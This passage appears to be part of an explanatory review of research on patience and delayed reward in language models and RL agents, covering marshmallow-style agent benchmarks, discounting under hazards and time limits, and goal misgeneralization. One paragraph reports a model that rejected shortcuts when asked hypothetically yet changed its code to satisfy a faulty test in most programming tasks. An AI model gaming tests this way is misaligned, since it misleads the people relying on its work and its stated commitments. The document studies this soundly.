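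Rios-Sialer and colleagues call the steering results "suggestive". The results come from one small model and mostly from one financial task. The same layers also carry information about how reliable a chain of reasoning has been so far, which is unrelated to time preference, so they aren't devoted to time preference alone. Steering also might not correct the errors with deadlines. If a user needs money in two years and the model chooses a payment in ten, steering it to favour the long term would probably make its choices worse.

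### Twenty chances to claim

In the experiments above, the model chooses once. In *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*, Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung (2026) instead asked a model to decide at every step whether to claim one marshmallow, scored as 1, or keep waiting. If it waited the full 20 minutes, it received two marshmallows, scored as 2. The payoffs match the 1-or-2 example, but here the prompt explains the rules and the model is not trained on the score.

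They ran this task 19,200 times with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, used eight models and 84,540 runs. Both experiments combined four conditions in every possible way:

- The agent could see what other agents had done or had no information about them.
- The prompt told it that it was a child, an adult or a senior, or gave no age.
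- The prompt told it that it craved sweets, liked them or felt neutral, or said nothing about this.
- A tool let it put questions to itself before answering, and using the tool was either required or optional.

In the larger experiment, agents waited to the end 82% of the time, averaged over conditions. About 6% claimed the marshmallow at the first opportunity. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite alone, 76% waited to the end and 12.5% claimed immediately.

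The table shows how each condition changed the odds that an agent still waiting would claim at a given step. A value above 1 means the agent was more likely to claim.

| Comparison | Eight models | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Child instead of adult | 8.65 | 66.3 |
| Senior instead of adult | 5.60 | 7.55 |
| Likes sweets instead of craving them | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Neutral about sweets instead of craving them | 0.26 | 0.03 |
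| No stated liking instead of craving them | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Question tool required instead of optional | 1.10 | 1.42 |
| No view of other agents | 0.99, not significant | 0.78 |

The personas had by far the largest effects. If an adult persona had a 1% chance of claiming at each step, it would complete 82% of 20-step waits. A child persona, with 8.65 times the odds of claiming, would complete about 19%. Requiring the question tool, with 1.10 times the odds, would lower the adult persona's figure only to 80%. These percentages are only illustrative because they assume a constant chance of claiming, whereas in the actual runs it was highest at the start.

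Manakina and colleagues found that 74% of agents waited to the end when they were required to use a self-questioning tool, compared with 78% when the tool was optional. The researchers had expected the requirement to help agents wait. They suggest that the questions may have drawn attention to the temptation, but they didn't test this explanation.

Seeing other agents made a difference for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite but not across the eight models. Even for Gemini, the share that waited to the end differed by less than one percentage point. The two papers also aren't independent evidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is one of the eight models, and it claimed early almost equally often in both, which suggests that the papers share many runs.

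The number of early claims also varied greatly between models. Bogdanov and colleagues classified 13,780 of them by the agent's stated reason, of which 15 came from GPT-4o-mini and 4,545 from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Agents that claimed early in the wait most often mentioned desire for the marshmallow, while those that claimed near the end more often weighed costs and benefits or said they were tired. Bogdanov and colleagues think the models are probably reproducing the way people write about self-control, and don't take this as evidence of real fatigue.

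When Manakina and colleagues removed both age and attitude to sweets from the prompt, almost every agent waited until the end. Most failures to wait therefore occurred when the prompt asked the model to play someone who might be expected to give in. These failures show that a persona can override the model's usual choice, but not that the model's own preference for the larger reward faded during the wait.

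### Waiting or following a familiar story

The models' training data probably includes many descriptions of the marshmallow task. The prompts name the marshmallow and promise a second one for waiting, so a model could recognize the experiment and give the answer that people usually admire. Familiarity with the task could also explain why child personas gave in more often. Replacing the marshmallow with an unfamiliar reward would make it harder for a model to rely on those descriptions.

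The experiments also kept the delay and the rewards fixed, so they can't be used to estimate an indifference point or a discount rate. An agent that always answered "I wait" would get a perfect score, so the experiments need control trials too.

Changing a name, a persona or the order of two options is a mild distribution shift, because the question is still of a familiar kind and states the amounts and the delay. None of these experiments tests whether a language model that waits in the marshmallow task would respond well when a reward does not arrive on time.

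### What stable answers could still predict

These objections matter less if the aim is to predict an assistant's advice. A user who asks whether to take money now or later is asking nearly the same question as Fish and colleagues. If the offer is $100 now or $107 in a year, a model that applies a rate of 3.8% will recommend waiting, and one that applies 11.3% will recommend taking the $100. The advice affects the user whether or not the model has any preference. A reliable implied rate could also help predict what an assistant that manages purchases or savings will do without asking the user.

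Some evidence suggests that answers on artificial tests can predict behaviour elsewhere. Fish and colleagues also measured how models balance a company's revenue against equal pay for its workers. Model families that favoured equality more strongly also tended to show a stronger liberal slant in separate studies of political bias. But Fish and colleagues did not make a similar comparison for patience.

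Ozer and Nti found that a model's stated choices can be a poor guide to its actions. They asked models about taking improper shortcuts at work, then gave them programming tasks in which one test contradicted the written specification. GPT-5.6 Sol rejected the shortcut in all 200 hypothetical cases, but changed its code to satisfy the faulty test in 103 of 120 programming tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also rejected every hypothetical shortcut, and they never cheated on the programming tasks. When Ozer and Nti added an instruction that the specification took priority, none of the seven models tested cheated.

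That experiment shows why researchers need to test whether answers about money predict patience, but it doesn't show that they fail to, because it was about following rules. Researchers could give each model money questions and a task in which it can accept a poor result now or keep working for a better one. The money questions would be useful if models with lower implied discount rates also kept working longer when the extra work was worthwhile.

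### Whether reinforcement learning causes the preference

None of these seven studies isolates the effect of reinforcement learning. Language models learn from a large body of human text and usually go through several later stages of training, and any part of this process could affect how they answer a question about money.

Mazyaki and colleagues come closest to a relevant comparison. The two models that followed instructions about time in their study were reasoning models, which they describe as trained with reinforcement learning. But these models also differ from the others in their training data, their design and whether they reason before answering, and the other models may have had reinforcement learning too. Tak and colleagues compared models with reasoning turned on and off, and found that reasoning made their choices more consistent, but this comparison doesn't measure the effect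 of the training that taught the models to reason.

To isolate the effect, researchers would need copies of one model that differed only in their reinforcement learning. Ma and colleagues came close when they trained the same models on AppWorld with γ = 0.95 and γ = 1. Researchers could ask both versions the same questions about money to test whether using a discount to train a model to finish early also makes it less willing to wait for a larger payment.

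## What happens when the delay, the risk or the time limit changes?

The delay in a question about money is stated in advance and can't change while the model answers, but an agent's environment can change. Suppose an agent learned to wait 20 steps for a reward of 2 when waiting was safe, and each step now carries a 4% chance of ending the episode with nothing. The agent survives the wait with probability $0.96^{20}$, or 0.44, so waiting yields 0.88 on average, compared with 1 for taking the smaller reward. Discounting at γ = 0.99 lowers the value of waiting further, to 0.72. An agent that keeps waiting as it did in training is now making the worse choice.

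Whether the agent should keep waiting depends on the size of the risk, when it begins and what the agent can lose. If the 4% risk begins when only ten steps remain, waiting is worth 1.20, so the agent should continue. In another case, the risk applies only to the reward of 2, and the agent can see when that reward has gone and still take the 1. Waiting from the start is then worth 1.23, so the agent is right to keep waiting.

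If the agent can't observe the risk, a frozen policy makes the same choice at the first step whatever the risk is.

A direct test would train an agent on the choice between 1 and 2, freeze its policy, and change only the delay or the risk. The closest experiments each lack part of this design. In one, the risk changes but the agent chooses only once, at the start. In others, the delay or the time limit changes but the agent has no smaller reward to give up, so these experiments test timing or persistence.

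### A risk that appears after training

Fedus and colleagues designed Pathworld to test agents under a risk that is absent from training. Path $i$ is $i^2$ steps long and ends in a reward of $i$, so path 3 gives 3 after 9 steps and path 5 gives 5 after 25. The agent picks a path at the start and can't turn back. In training, a hyperbolic discount stands in for the risk. In the test, the environment draws a new hazard for each episode from an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.05. The agent can't see the hazard, and its score is the undiscounted reward.

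Under that risk, the average payoff of path $i$ is

$$\frac{i}{1+0.05\,i^2}.$$

This gives 2.07 for path 3, 2.22 for paths 4 and 5, 2.14 for path 6 and 1.67 for path 10. Fedus and colleagues compared the true payoffs with the estimates of agents that made different assumptions about the risk. The table shows the squared error, averaged over the paths.

| True hazard in the test | Agent's assumption | Error |
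|---|---|---|
| Exponential, mean 0.05 | The same | 0.002 |
| Exponential, mean 0.05 | Mean twice as high | 0.49 |
| Exponential, mean 0.05 | Mean half as high | 0.81 |
| Exponential, mean 0.05 | Mean four times as high | 1.28 |
| Exponential, mean 0.05 | A single γ, several values tried | 0.57 to 2.81 |
| Uniform, mean 0.05 | Exponential, mean 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Uniform, mean 0.05 | γ = 0.975 | 0.27 |
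| Uniform, mean 0.05 | γ = 0.95 | 0.47 |
| Uniform, mean 0.05 | γ = 0.99 | 4.03 |

Fedus and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they conclude that hyperbolic discounting is preferable even when the agent's assumption is wrong. The best single γ had a smaller error than the hyperbolic agent that assumed half the true hazard, and under the uniform distribution γ = 0.975 did almost as well as the hyperbola. It is hard to do much better than a well-chosen γ, although a badly chosen one can do far worse.

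These errors in the estimated values reduce the agent's reward only if they change its choice. By the formula above, an agent that assumes twice the true hazard would take path 3 and earn 7% less than on the best path. One that assumes half the true hazard would take path 6 and earn 4% less. Misjudging the hazard by a factor of two therefore reduces the reward only slightly here.

An agent with γ = 0.975 also picks one of the best paths, but Fedus and colleagues point out that it can choose badly when that path isn't available. Given a choice between path 1 and path 10, it values them at 0.98 and 0.80 and takes path 1, which yields 0.95 on average. Path 10 would have yielded 1.67. The single γ undervalues long paths because it doesn't account for the episodes in which the hazard is low.

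Pathworld shows that a designer who knows roughly how large a risk will be can prepare an agent for it, even if the agent did not face that risk in training. But the agent cannot respond if the journey is more dangerous than expected.

### Estimating the risk during use

An agent that makes the same choice repeatedly can revise its estimate of the hazard. Suppose it starts with an exponential distribution of mean $k$, as in Pathworld, but the hazard now stays the same from one episode to the next. After $T$ steps of waiting in total, with $n$ losses, the expected hazard is

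$$\frac{(n+1)\,k}{1+kT}.$$

With no losses, this is the falling hazard behind hyperbolic discounting. Every loss raises it. The chance of surviving another $D$ steps is

$$\left(\frac{1+kT}{1+k(T+D)}\right)^{n+1}.$$

With $k = 0.01$ and γ = 0.99, an agent with no experience values waiting 20 steps for the reward of 2 at 1.36. If the true risk is 4% per step, the agent will typically lose five of its first nine waits, over about 125 steps. It will then estimate that waiting is worth 0.98, so it should start taking the reward of 1.

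A long safe history makes the agent much slower to switch. If it had already waited 1,000 steps without a loss, it would need about 70 losses before it switched, because the formula gives old and new evidence equal weight. If the hazard is likely to change, the agent should give recent waits more weight, although this makes its estimate noisier.

Once the agent starts taking the 1, it stops learning about the risk. In the first case, a single completed wait would raise the estimated value back to 1.02, but an agent that always takes the option with the higher estimate never waits. It has to try waiting occasionally to find out whether the danger has passed.

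The agent also needs a way to act on its estimate. If its value function takes the discount factor γ as an input, the designer or the agent can lower γ without retraining. Fedus and colleagues trace the use of γ as an input to earlier work on learning many timescales at once. A 4% risk on top of γ = 0.99 corresponds to γ = 0.95, and at that value taking the 1 is better. Lowering γ works if training covered values that low and if a loss ends the episode. If the agent could still take the 1 after losing the 2, a lower γ would make it take the 1 immediately even though waiting is worth 1.23.

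### When to stop waiting

A change in the delay is harder to handle when the agent doesn't know how long the wait will be. Suppose the reward of 2 is equally likely to arrive at each step from 1 to 20. After five steps with no reward, the remaining wait is between 1 and 15 steps, and staying is worth about 1.85, up from 1.80 at the start.

In another environment, half of the rewards arrive by step 5 and the rest at step 100. If no reward has arrived after five steps, the agent has 95 more to wait. Staying is then worth 0.77, compared with 1 for quitting.

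The table shows the average return from three plans, with γ = 0.99. In the second environment, the early rewards are spread evenly over the first five steps.

| Plan | Arrival at any step from 1 to 20 | Arrival by step 5 or at step 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Take the 1 immediately | 1 | 1 |
| Wait five steps, then take the 1 | 1.20 | 1.45 |
| Wait until the 2 arrives | 1.80 | 1.34 |

In the second environment, the best plan is to wait for a while and then quit, and the agent can choose this plan before the wait begins. Its preferences haven't changed when it leaves at step 5, though an observer might mistake this for a preference reversal. If a designer moved this agent to the first environment with its policy frozen, it would keep leaving at step 5 and lose a third of the available return.

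At γ = 0.99, a chance above about 1% that the reward of 2 arrives on the next step is enough to justify staying for that step. In the first environment, this chance is one in fifteen after five empty steps and keeps rising, while in the second it drops to zero. A chance below 1% isn't enough to justify quitting, because a reward that is impossible on the next step may be certain on the one after.

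The psychologists Joseph McGuire and Joseph Kable developed this explanation of why people abandon waits they had meant to complete. On their account, quitting can follow from a reasonable belief about when the reward will come, without any failure of self-control. *The effects of acute stress on the calibration of persistence* shows how to calculate the best time to give up when trials repeat. If a person gives up at time $t$, the average earnings in dollars per second are

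$$R_t = \frac{0.10\,p_t}{\tau_t\,p_t + t\,(1-p_t) + 2}.$$

Here $p_t$ is the share of rewards that arrive before $t$, $\tau_t$ is their average delay, and each reward is 10 cents. The denominator is the average length of a trial, including a two-second pause before the next one. The best giving-up time was 20 seconds in the condition that favoured persistence and 2.22 seconds in the other.

For example, if delays were spread evenly from 0 to 20 seconds, someone who always waited for the reward would earn 0.83 cents per second. Someone who gave up after 5 seconds would earn 0.39, because three quarters of the waits would end without a reward.

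People adjust how long they wait when the distribution of delays changes. In *High monetary reward rates and caloric rewards decrease temporal persistence*, Fung, Bode and Murawski (2017) gave 50 fasting participants alternating blocks of trials, with the delays in each block drawn from one of two distributions. Participants were more likely to quit in the blocks whose distribution allowed a higher maximum rate of earnings.

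The task in *Multiple Facets of Value-Based Decision Making in Major Depressive Disorder* comes even closer to testing changed conditions. Participants could wait for 30 cents or take 2 cents and move on. In the first seven-minute block, the best strategy was to wait as long as necessary. In the second, it was to quit if the money hadn't arrived by a certain point. An experimenter could give an artificial agent the same two blocks if its memory carried over between trials.

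### Training on varied delays

The obvious way to prepare an agent for a new delay is to vary the delay in training. The agent then gets examples on both sides of the point where waiting stops being worthwhile, which is about 69 steps at γ = 0.99. If it can see the delay at the start, it can learn from these examples whether to wait for a given delay.

If the agent can't see the delay, it learns a single stopping rule for all the delays it trains on. Suppose the delay is 20 steps in half of the episodes and 200 in the other half. The best rule is to wait until step 20 and then take the 1 if the 2 hasn't arrived, which earns 1.23 on average. If the delay then becomes 30 steps in every episode, the agent still quits at step 20 and earns 0.82, less than if it had never waited. Waiting ten more steps would have earned 1.48. Training on varied delays didn't help because none of them was a little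 longer than 20 steps.

A policy that follows such a rule also has to keep track of time. In *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents*, an agent was trained to observe and then reproduce ten intervals. The version with a recurrent network could also reproduce intervals it hadn't trained on, including some outside the training range, so it hadn't just memorized the ten durations. The version without recurrent memory generalized less well, and its responses drifted towards the middle of the range, too long for the shortest intervals and too short for the longest. In a waiting task, that error would make the agent leave too early when the delay is long.

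An agent sometimes doesn't need a sense of time. Pednekar, Garrido-Pérez and colleagues (2026), in *Chronocooked*, built a kitchen in which an agent puts an onion in an oven with a hidden timer, waits for soup to cook and delivers it for a reward of 1. Trying to take the soup too early has no effect and no penalty, so an agent that tries at every step gets it as soon as it is ready, however long it takes to cook.

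To detect this, Pednekar and colleagues record the oven time at which the agent begins an unbroken series of checks that ends with the soup. A value of zero means the agent checked from the start, while a value close to the cooking time is evidence that it learned the interval.

An agent with a better sense of time can cope worse when the delay changes. Suppose two agents trained with a cooking time of 20 steps, and the oven now needs only 10. An agent that waits until step 20 collects the soup ten steps late and loses about 10% of its discounted reward at γ = 0.99, while one that checks constantly loses nothing. Constant checking is safe here only because a failed check carries no penalty. In the choice between rewards of 1 and 2, the only action besides waiting takes the smaller reward and ends the episode, so the agent can't check early without giving up the larger one.

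Pednekar and colleagues also tested how well agents adapt to new timing requirements. A recurrent network modelled on biological neurons adapted better than an LSTM with more parameters. But the agents kept training as the requirements changed, so the test measures how quickly they relearn. A frozen policy might do much worse.

*Deep reinforcement learning with time-scale invariant memory* (2024) instead changes the agent's memory. A scale-invariant memory represents elapsed time so that a sequence of events produces a similar pattern when it is stretched out. In one task, based on an experiment with rats, the agent classifies six intervals as short or long. Pednekar and colleagues report that this kind of memory improved performance and learning efficiency across timescales. It could help an agent recognize that a wait has doubled, but the agent would still have to work out whether the longer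 wait is worthwhile.

### Time limits

A time limit can make patience pointless. If an episode now ends after 15 steps, the reward of 2 at step 20 never arrives. The agent should then take the immediate reward of 1, but it can do so only if it knows about the limit.

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) uses a task called Last Moment to show why an agent may need information about the time left. The agent can stay where it is for no reward or jump for a reward of 1, after which it loses 1 at every remaining step. The best plan is to stay until the last step and then jump. An agent that isn't told how much time is left can't learn this plan, and the best it can do is never jump.

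Pardo and colleagues note that counting elapsed steps is enough if the time limit never varies. If the limit changes, the agent can no longer use the count to work out how many steps remain. For example, an agent trained with a limit of 20 steps learns to jump on the twentieth. If the limit becomes 30, it still jumps on the twentieth step, so it earns 1 and then loses 10. If the limit becomes 15, the episode ends before it jumps, and it earns nothing. An agent that receives the number of steps remaining can act correctly in both cases, although under the longer limit it starts with a number larger than any it saw in training.

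The remaining time can also change how much risk an agent should take. In another of their tasks, a driver is stuck behind a queue of cars, nine places from an exit. Staying in the queue moves the car forward half of the time. Overtaking moves it forward 80% of the time but causes a crash, which ends the episode, 10% of the time. With plenty of time left, the driver should be patient and stay in the queue. With only nine steps left, it must move forward at every step to reach the exit, and its chance of doing so is 0.2% if it stays in the queue and 13% if it keeps overtaking. Agents that could see the remaining time learned to adapt in this way. Agents that couldn't see it learned habits that depended only on their position and differed between training runs.

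Pardo and colleagues also added the remaining time to the observations in 19 simulated robot-control tasks. Agents trained with PPO improved significantly, and the benefit was clearest at γ = 1, where agents without this information often became unstable.

Giving an agent the remaining time is harmful if the time limit exists only in training. Designers often cut episodes short so that the agent encounters a wider range of situations, even when the real task has no end. In a simulated task with a one-legged hopping robot, the agent that was given the remaining time learned to throw itself forward just before the episode ended. This increased the distance it covered, but it would have fallen if the episode had continued.

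For tasks like this, Pardo and colleagues recommend a change in how the agent learns from the last step. An episode that truly ends has no later rewards, so the agent learns only from the final reward $r$. If a timer cut the episode off, the agent should learn from

$$r + \gamma\,\hat{v}(s'),$$

where $\hat{v}(s')$ is its estimate of what it would have earned from the next state onward. For example, suppose a designer cuts training episodes in the 1-or-2 task after ten steps. Treating the cut as a real ending teaches the agent that ten steps of waiting lead to nothing. With the correction, it credits the wait with the value of being at step 10, which is 1.81. It can learn that value only if some episodes begin later in the wait, and Pardo and colleagues likewise advise varying the starting states.

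One experiment used a grid with a reward of 50 in one corner and 20 in the opposite corner, and each episode lasted three steps. The standard agent always headed for the nearer reward, even when it couldn't arrive in time. The corrected agent learned to head for the larger reward, which is the right choice when the real task has no time limit.

The corrected hopping agent trained on episodes of a few hundred steps and then kept hopping for at least a million. A second agent learned to push a cube to a series of targets in episodes of 50 steps, and it did far better than the standard agent when both ran for 1,000 steps. Both corrected agents could handle a much longer time limit than the one they trained with, but the task was the same at every step, and neither agent had to decide whether the extra time was worth using.

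### Goals that are farther away

Sometimes a reward comes later because the agent has farther to travel. In *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025) ask when an agent that trained on nearby goals can also reach distant ones. They use a learned distance between states that obeys the triangle inequality, so a route through an intermediate point is never shorter than the direct distance to the goal. An agent that always reduces the learned distance can take the same action whether it is heading for the goal or for a waypoint on the best route there.

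The proof assumes that the agent acts optimally between any two states less than a distance $c$ apart. The agent can then reach a goal up to $2c$ away by using the halfway point as a waypoint, and the same argument extends this to $4c$, $8c$ and so on. The assumption must hold everywhere, including near the distant goal.

Real agents succeed less often each time the distance to the goal doubles. Myers and colleagues use η for the fraction of its success rate that an agent keeps after one doubling. In a small navigation task, η was about 0.8 for a method built around the triangle inequality and about 0.5 for some simpler methods. If η stayed the same with each doubling, the first method would keep about half of its success rate at eight times the original distance, and the simpler ones would keep about an eighth.

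Myers and colleagues also define the agent's reach as its success rate summed over all distances, and show that it is infinite when η is at least 0.5. An agent with infinite reach may still seldom succeed at long distances. With η = 0.5, its success rate at a thousand times the distance would be about 0.1%.

They then trained simulated four-legged and humanoid robots on goals up to 10 metres away and tested them on more distant ones, up to 50 metres for the humanoid. Methods that used the triangle inequality generalized better, but none generalized perfectly.

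The proof doesn't apply to waiting, because it covers new combinations of familiar states. An agent that has always received the reward of 2 at step 20 has never been in the state of having waited 25 steps. Even an agent that reaches every distant goal may have chosen the wrong goal. At γ = 0.99, an agent that persists for 200 steps to collect a reward of 2 has generalized its skill, but taking the reward of 1 would have been the better choice.

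### Agents that stop too soon

The step limit used in training can also affect how long a language-model agent keeps working. In *Thinking vs. Doing*, Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained agents on tasks in WebArena, a set of simulated websites, with a limit of 5, 10 or 20 steps, and then tested them with a limit of 30. Most tasks need about six steps.

The agent trained with five steps often stopped early even when it had many more steps available. Its performance improved quickly at first and then declined with further training. The training method explains much of this, because it keeps only successful attempts and makes their actions more likely, and every success under a five-step limit is short. The agent never trains on an attempt in which it explores, turns back and then succeeds. Shen and colleagues add that the short limit also produced fewer successes and less training data,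 so a loss of persistence may not explain the whole decline.

The agent trained with the longer limit of 20 steps learned slowly. At first it treated going back and clicking on random links as useful because these actions appeared in successful attempts, which is a failure of credit assignment. The longer limit helped on complicated sites but made little difference on simple ones.

Shen and colleagues therefore started with a limit of 10 steps and raised it to 30 during training. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed on the full WebArena test and on WebVoyager, which uses real websites.

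| Training | WebVoyager, 427 tasks | WebArena, 812 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.8 | 18.3 |
| Limit of 10 steps | 59.1 | 23.8 |
| Limit of 30 steps | 45.2 | 19.0 |
| Limit raised from 10 to 30 | 64.8 | 26.1 |

The agent's attempts became steadily shorter with a fixed limit of 10, but quickly grew longer and less purposeful with a fixed limit of 30. When the limit rose, attempts became shorter at first and then longer, which suggests the agent learned to finish simple tasks before it learned to explore.

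The extra exploration didn't always help. On the GitHub tasks, the agent with the rising limit succeeded 45% of the time, compared with 71% for the agent with the limit of 10. The gap on Amazon was about the same size. Shen and colleagues found that the agent with the rising limit sometimes left a site to search the web when the site's own filters would have sufficed. Each site had only about 33 tasks, but the gaps are large enough to take seriously.

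Even an agent without this training may stop too soon. When Shen and colleagues asked an untrained agent to reconsider each time it declared a task complete, its success rate rose from 23% to at least 28%. It changed its action about a quarter of the time. Repeated requests could also make it abandon a correct answer, so prompting an agent this way doesn't teach it to judge when it has finished.

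### Agents that carry on too long

Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, found signs of both errors in agents that work through a computer's command line. They used imitation learning, which involved no reward or discount factor, to train versions of an 8-billion-parameter model on about 59,000 recordings of a stronger model. The agents differed only in how much of each recording they learned from, which ranged from about 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. Each agent attempted every task in Terminal-Bench eight times.

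| Tokens used from each recording | 4,000 | 8,000 | 12,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 78 | 97 | 111 | 110 |
| Successes after an error | 61 | 72 | 82 | 83 |
| Tasks solved at least once | 24 | 25 | 29 | 26 |
| Training time in hours | 10 | 22 | 35 | 51 |

The agent trained on the shortest extracts tended to give up after something went wrong. Its extracts often ended before the stronger model recovered from a mistake, so the agent had few recoveries to imitate. On a task that requires repairing a failed software build, the 4,000-token agent succeeded in two of eight attempts and the 16,000-token agent in seven.

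Dang and colleagues argue that the agent with the longest extracts persisted too long. Its successful attempts averaged 12.7 rounds of commands, compared with 10.8 for the 12,000-token agent, but it had no more successes in total. In some failed attempts at a task to collect data from a web page, it wrote a working program, noticed a small formatting problem and broke the program while trying to fix it.

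The evidence that agents give up too soon is stronger than the evidence that they persist too long. The 16,000-token agent's attempts were longer on average, but that needn't mean wasted effort. The two agents with the longest extracts solved partly different tasks, and some of the tasks on which the 16,000-token agent did better need 20 or more rounds. On the web-page task, the 8,000-token agent succeeded in all eight attempts, the 12,000-token agent in three and the 16,000-token agent in five. Persisting too long can't explain why the 12,000-token agent did worst, because its attempts were no longer than the 8,000-token agent's.

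As a remedy, Dang and colleagues trained an agent on 8,000 tokens per recording and then continued with longer extracts, keeping only those that the partly trained model predicted best. The best version, which used extracts of 16,000 tokens, reached 126 successful attempts. Using all of the longer extracts in the second stage gave 123, and using a random three quarters of them gave 122. Most of the improvement over 110 therefore came from training in two stages, which also gave the agent more training, and little came from selecting recordings.

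## What if the agent has learned to wait for the wrong reason?

An agent can respond correctly to every delay and risk in its training and still follow the wrong rule. Suppose a designer adds the light from the earlier test plan to the 1-or-2 choice. The light is green in every training episode where the 2 will arrive and red in all the others. The agent also sees the size and delay of the later reward as numbers.

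An agent that waits in the green episodes may have learned to wait when the light is green, or to wait when the later reward is worth the delay. Both rules choose the same action in every training episode. At γ = 0.99, with half of the episodes green, both earn 1.32 on average, so the training rewards don't favour either rule. The table shows what happens when the light no longer indicates whether the later reward is worth the delay.

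| Condition | Waits for the light | Waits for the payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Green, 2 after 20 steps (as in training) | waits, earns 1.64 | waits, earns 1.64 |
| Red, no later reward (as in training) | takes the 1 | takes the 1 |
| Green, no later reward | waits forever, earns 0 | takes the 1 |
| Green, 2 after 200 steps | waits, earns 0.27 | takes the 1 |
| Red, 2 after 20 steps | takes the 1 | waits, earns 1.64 |
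| Green until step 10, then red, 2 after 20 steps | takes the 1 at step 10, earns 0.90 | waits, earns 1.64 |

The agent that follows the light looks endlessly patient when the light is falsely green and impatient when it is falsely red. An observer can't infer from either behavior how much the agent values the later reward.

### A wrong goal or a lost skill

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two ways an agent can fail in new conditions. It can stop doing anything sensible, which is a capability failure, or it can still act competently but appear to pursue something other than the reward it was trained on, which is goal misgeneralization. Goal misgeneralization can happen even when the reward function is correct, as in the light example.

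*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds that the agent must still be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new conditions. The agent counts as capable if a little extra training or prompting would be enough for it to achieve that goal. The definition concerns only behaviour, so the network needn't represent a goal.

Langosco and colleagues tested a statistical method for telling the two failures apart. It compares how well an agent's path is explained by heading for some location and by following a fixed rule for reacting to the square in front of it. In tests on artificial paths through a grid, the method gave a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed to a path that led reliably to the goal's old location, and 7% to one that wandered at random until it met a memorized route. The method would be less useful for waiting, because the fixed rule "always do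 nothing" fits a long wait perfectly, so a designer would still need control trials.

### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives a reward of 10. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels that all had the coin at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents usually ran past it to the end of the level. No larger reward was waiting there. The discount factor was 0.999, which gives an effective horizon of 1,000 steps, so differences in how the agents valued time don't explain why they ran past the coin.

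Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and measured how often an agent got the coin by accident. Their trained agent got it in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, compared with 55.50% for a simple program that only moved right, sometimes jumping.

Langosco and colleagues also found that the policy and the value function had learned different substitutes for the coin. The value function's estimates were highest just before the end wall, and whether a coin was visible made no clear difference. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent went through it in all 114 cases where it got that far, leaving the place where its value estimates were highest. A designer who inspects the value function to find out why an agent waits could therefore get the wrong answer.

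### Keys that open nothing

Langosco and colleagues' keys-and-chests experiment is closer to patience because the agent must do unrewarded work before it gets any reward. It moves through a maze, picks up keys and uses each one to open a chest, which is the only action that earns a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful, but the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

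The agents routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chests, although they needed only half of the keys. Sometimes an agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display. Langosco and colleagues describe the learned behavior as collecting as many keys as possible and sometimes visiting chests. They suggest this was easier to learn because keys provide more frequent feedback than chests.

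In the keys-and-chests experiment, the reported test returns were much lower than the training returns, but this comparison can mislead if the test mazes allow fewer chests to be opened. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using 3 keys and 10 chests in training and 10 keys and 3 chests in the test, so an agent can open at most three chests in either.

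The harm from collecting extra keys depends on how much time the agent has. Suppose each pickup or opening takes 10 steps. An agent that collects three keys and then opens three chests finishes at step 60, while one that collects all ten keys first finishes at step 130. At γ = 0.999, the delay reduces the return by only 7%. But if the episode ends after 100 steps, the agent that collects every key earns nothing.

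In Shah and colleagues' Monster Gridworld, agents give up apples to collect shields that protect them from monsters. An apple adds 1 to the reward, and colliding with a monster subtracts 1 unless the agent carries a shield, in which case the collision destroys both the shield and the monster. Collecting shields instead of apples is worthwhile while monsters remain. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around them during training. In 200-step tests, they often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields instead of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced a world without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on the full 200 steps.

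### What carries over to waiting

None of these experiments tested patience. The CoinRun agents had only one reward to collect. The agents in keys and chests delayed collecting rewards they could have taken, but no larger reward depended on the delay. In Monster Gridworld, a shield prevented a later loss rather than earning a larger reward, and the agent didn't have to wait.

The results apply to the light example only if a network can come to rely on a light as readily as on a location or an object, the light is easier to learn than the numbers for amount and delay, and it matches the payoff in nearly all training episodes. These assumptions are plausible, but a designer would have to test them by training agents with the light and then separating it from the payoff.

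An agent may keep waiting even when it can see that its waits are failing. Another of Shah and colleagues' agents learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent kept following and did far worse than a random policy. It could observe the penalties, but it had never trained with a partner that was wrong. Similarly, an agent with a frozen policy might keep waiting under a green light after many unrewarded waits if the light was always reliable in training.

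### Breaking the link in training

The most direct remedy is to separate the cue from the reward in some training episodes. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of CoinRun training levels greatly reduced the failure, and that more variation helped further. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that the necessary share differs between tasks. With ordinary training, about 10% of levels had to separate the cue from the reward in keys and chests, and in a maze where the cheese was otherwise always in one corner, but 1% was enough in a maze where the cheese was otherwise always on a dish.

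They also prove that training can fail when only a small share of levels separate the intended goal from a substitute. Training rarely finds the best policy, so the theorem assumes it can stop anywhere within ε of the best return, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the share of separating levels is no more than ε, a policy that pursues the substitute everywhere can still count as successfully trained. The theorem does not show that this outcome is likely.

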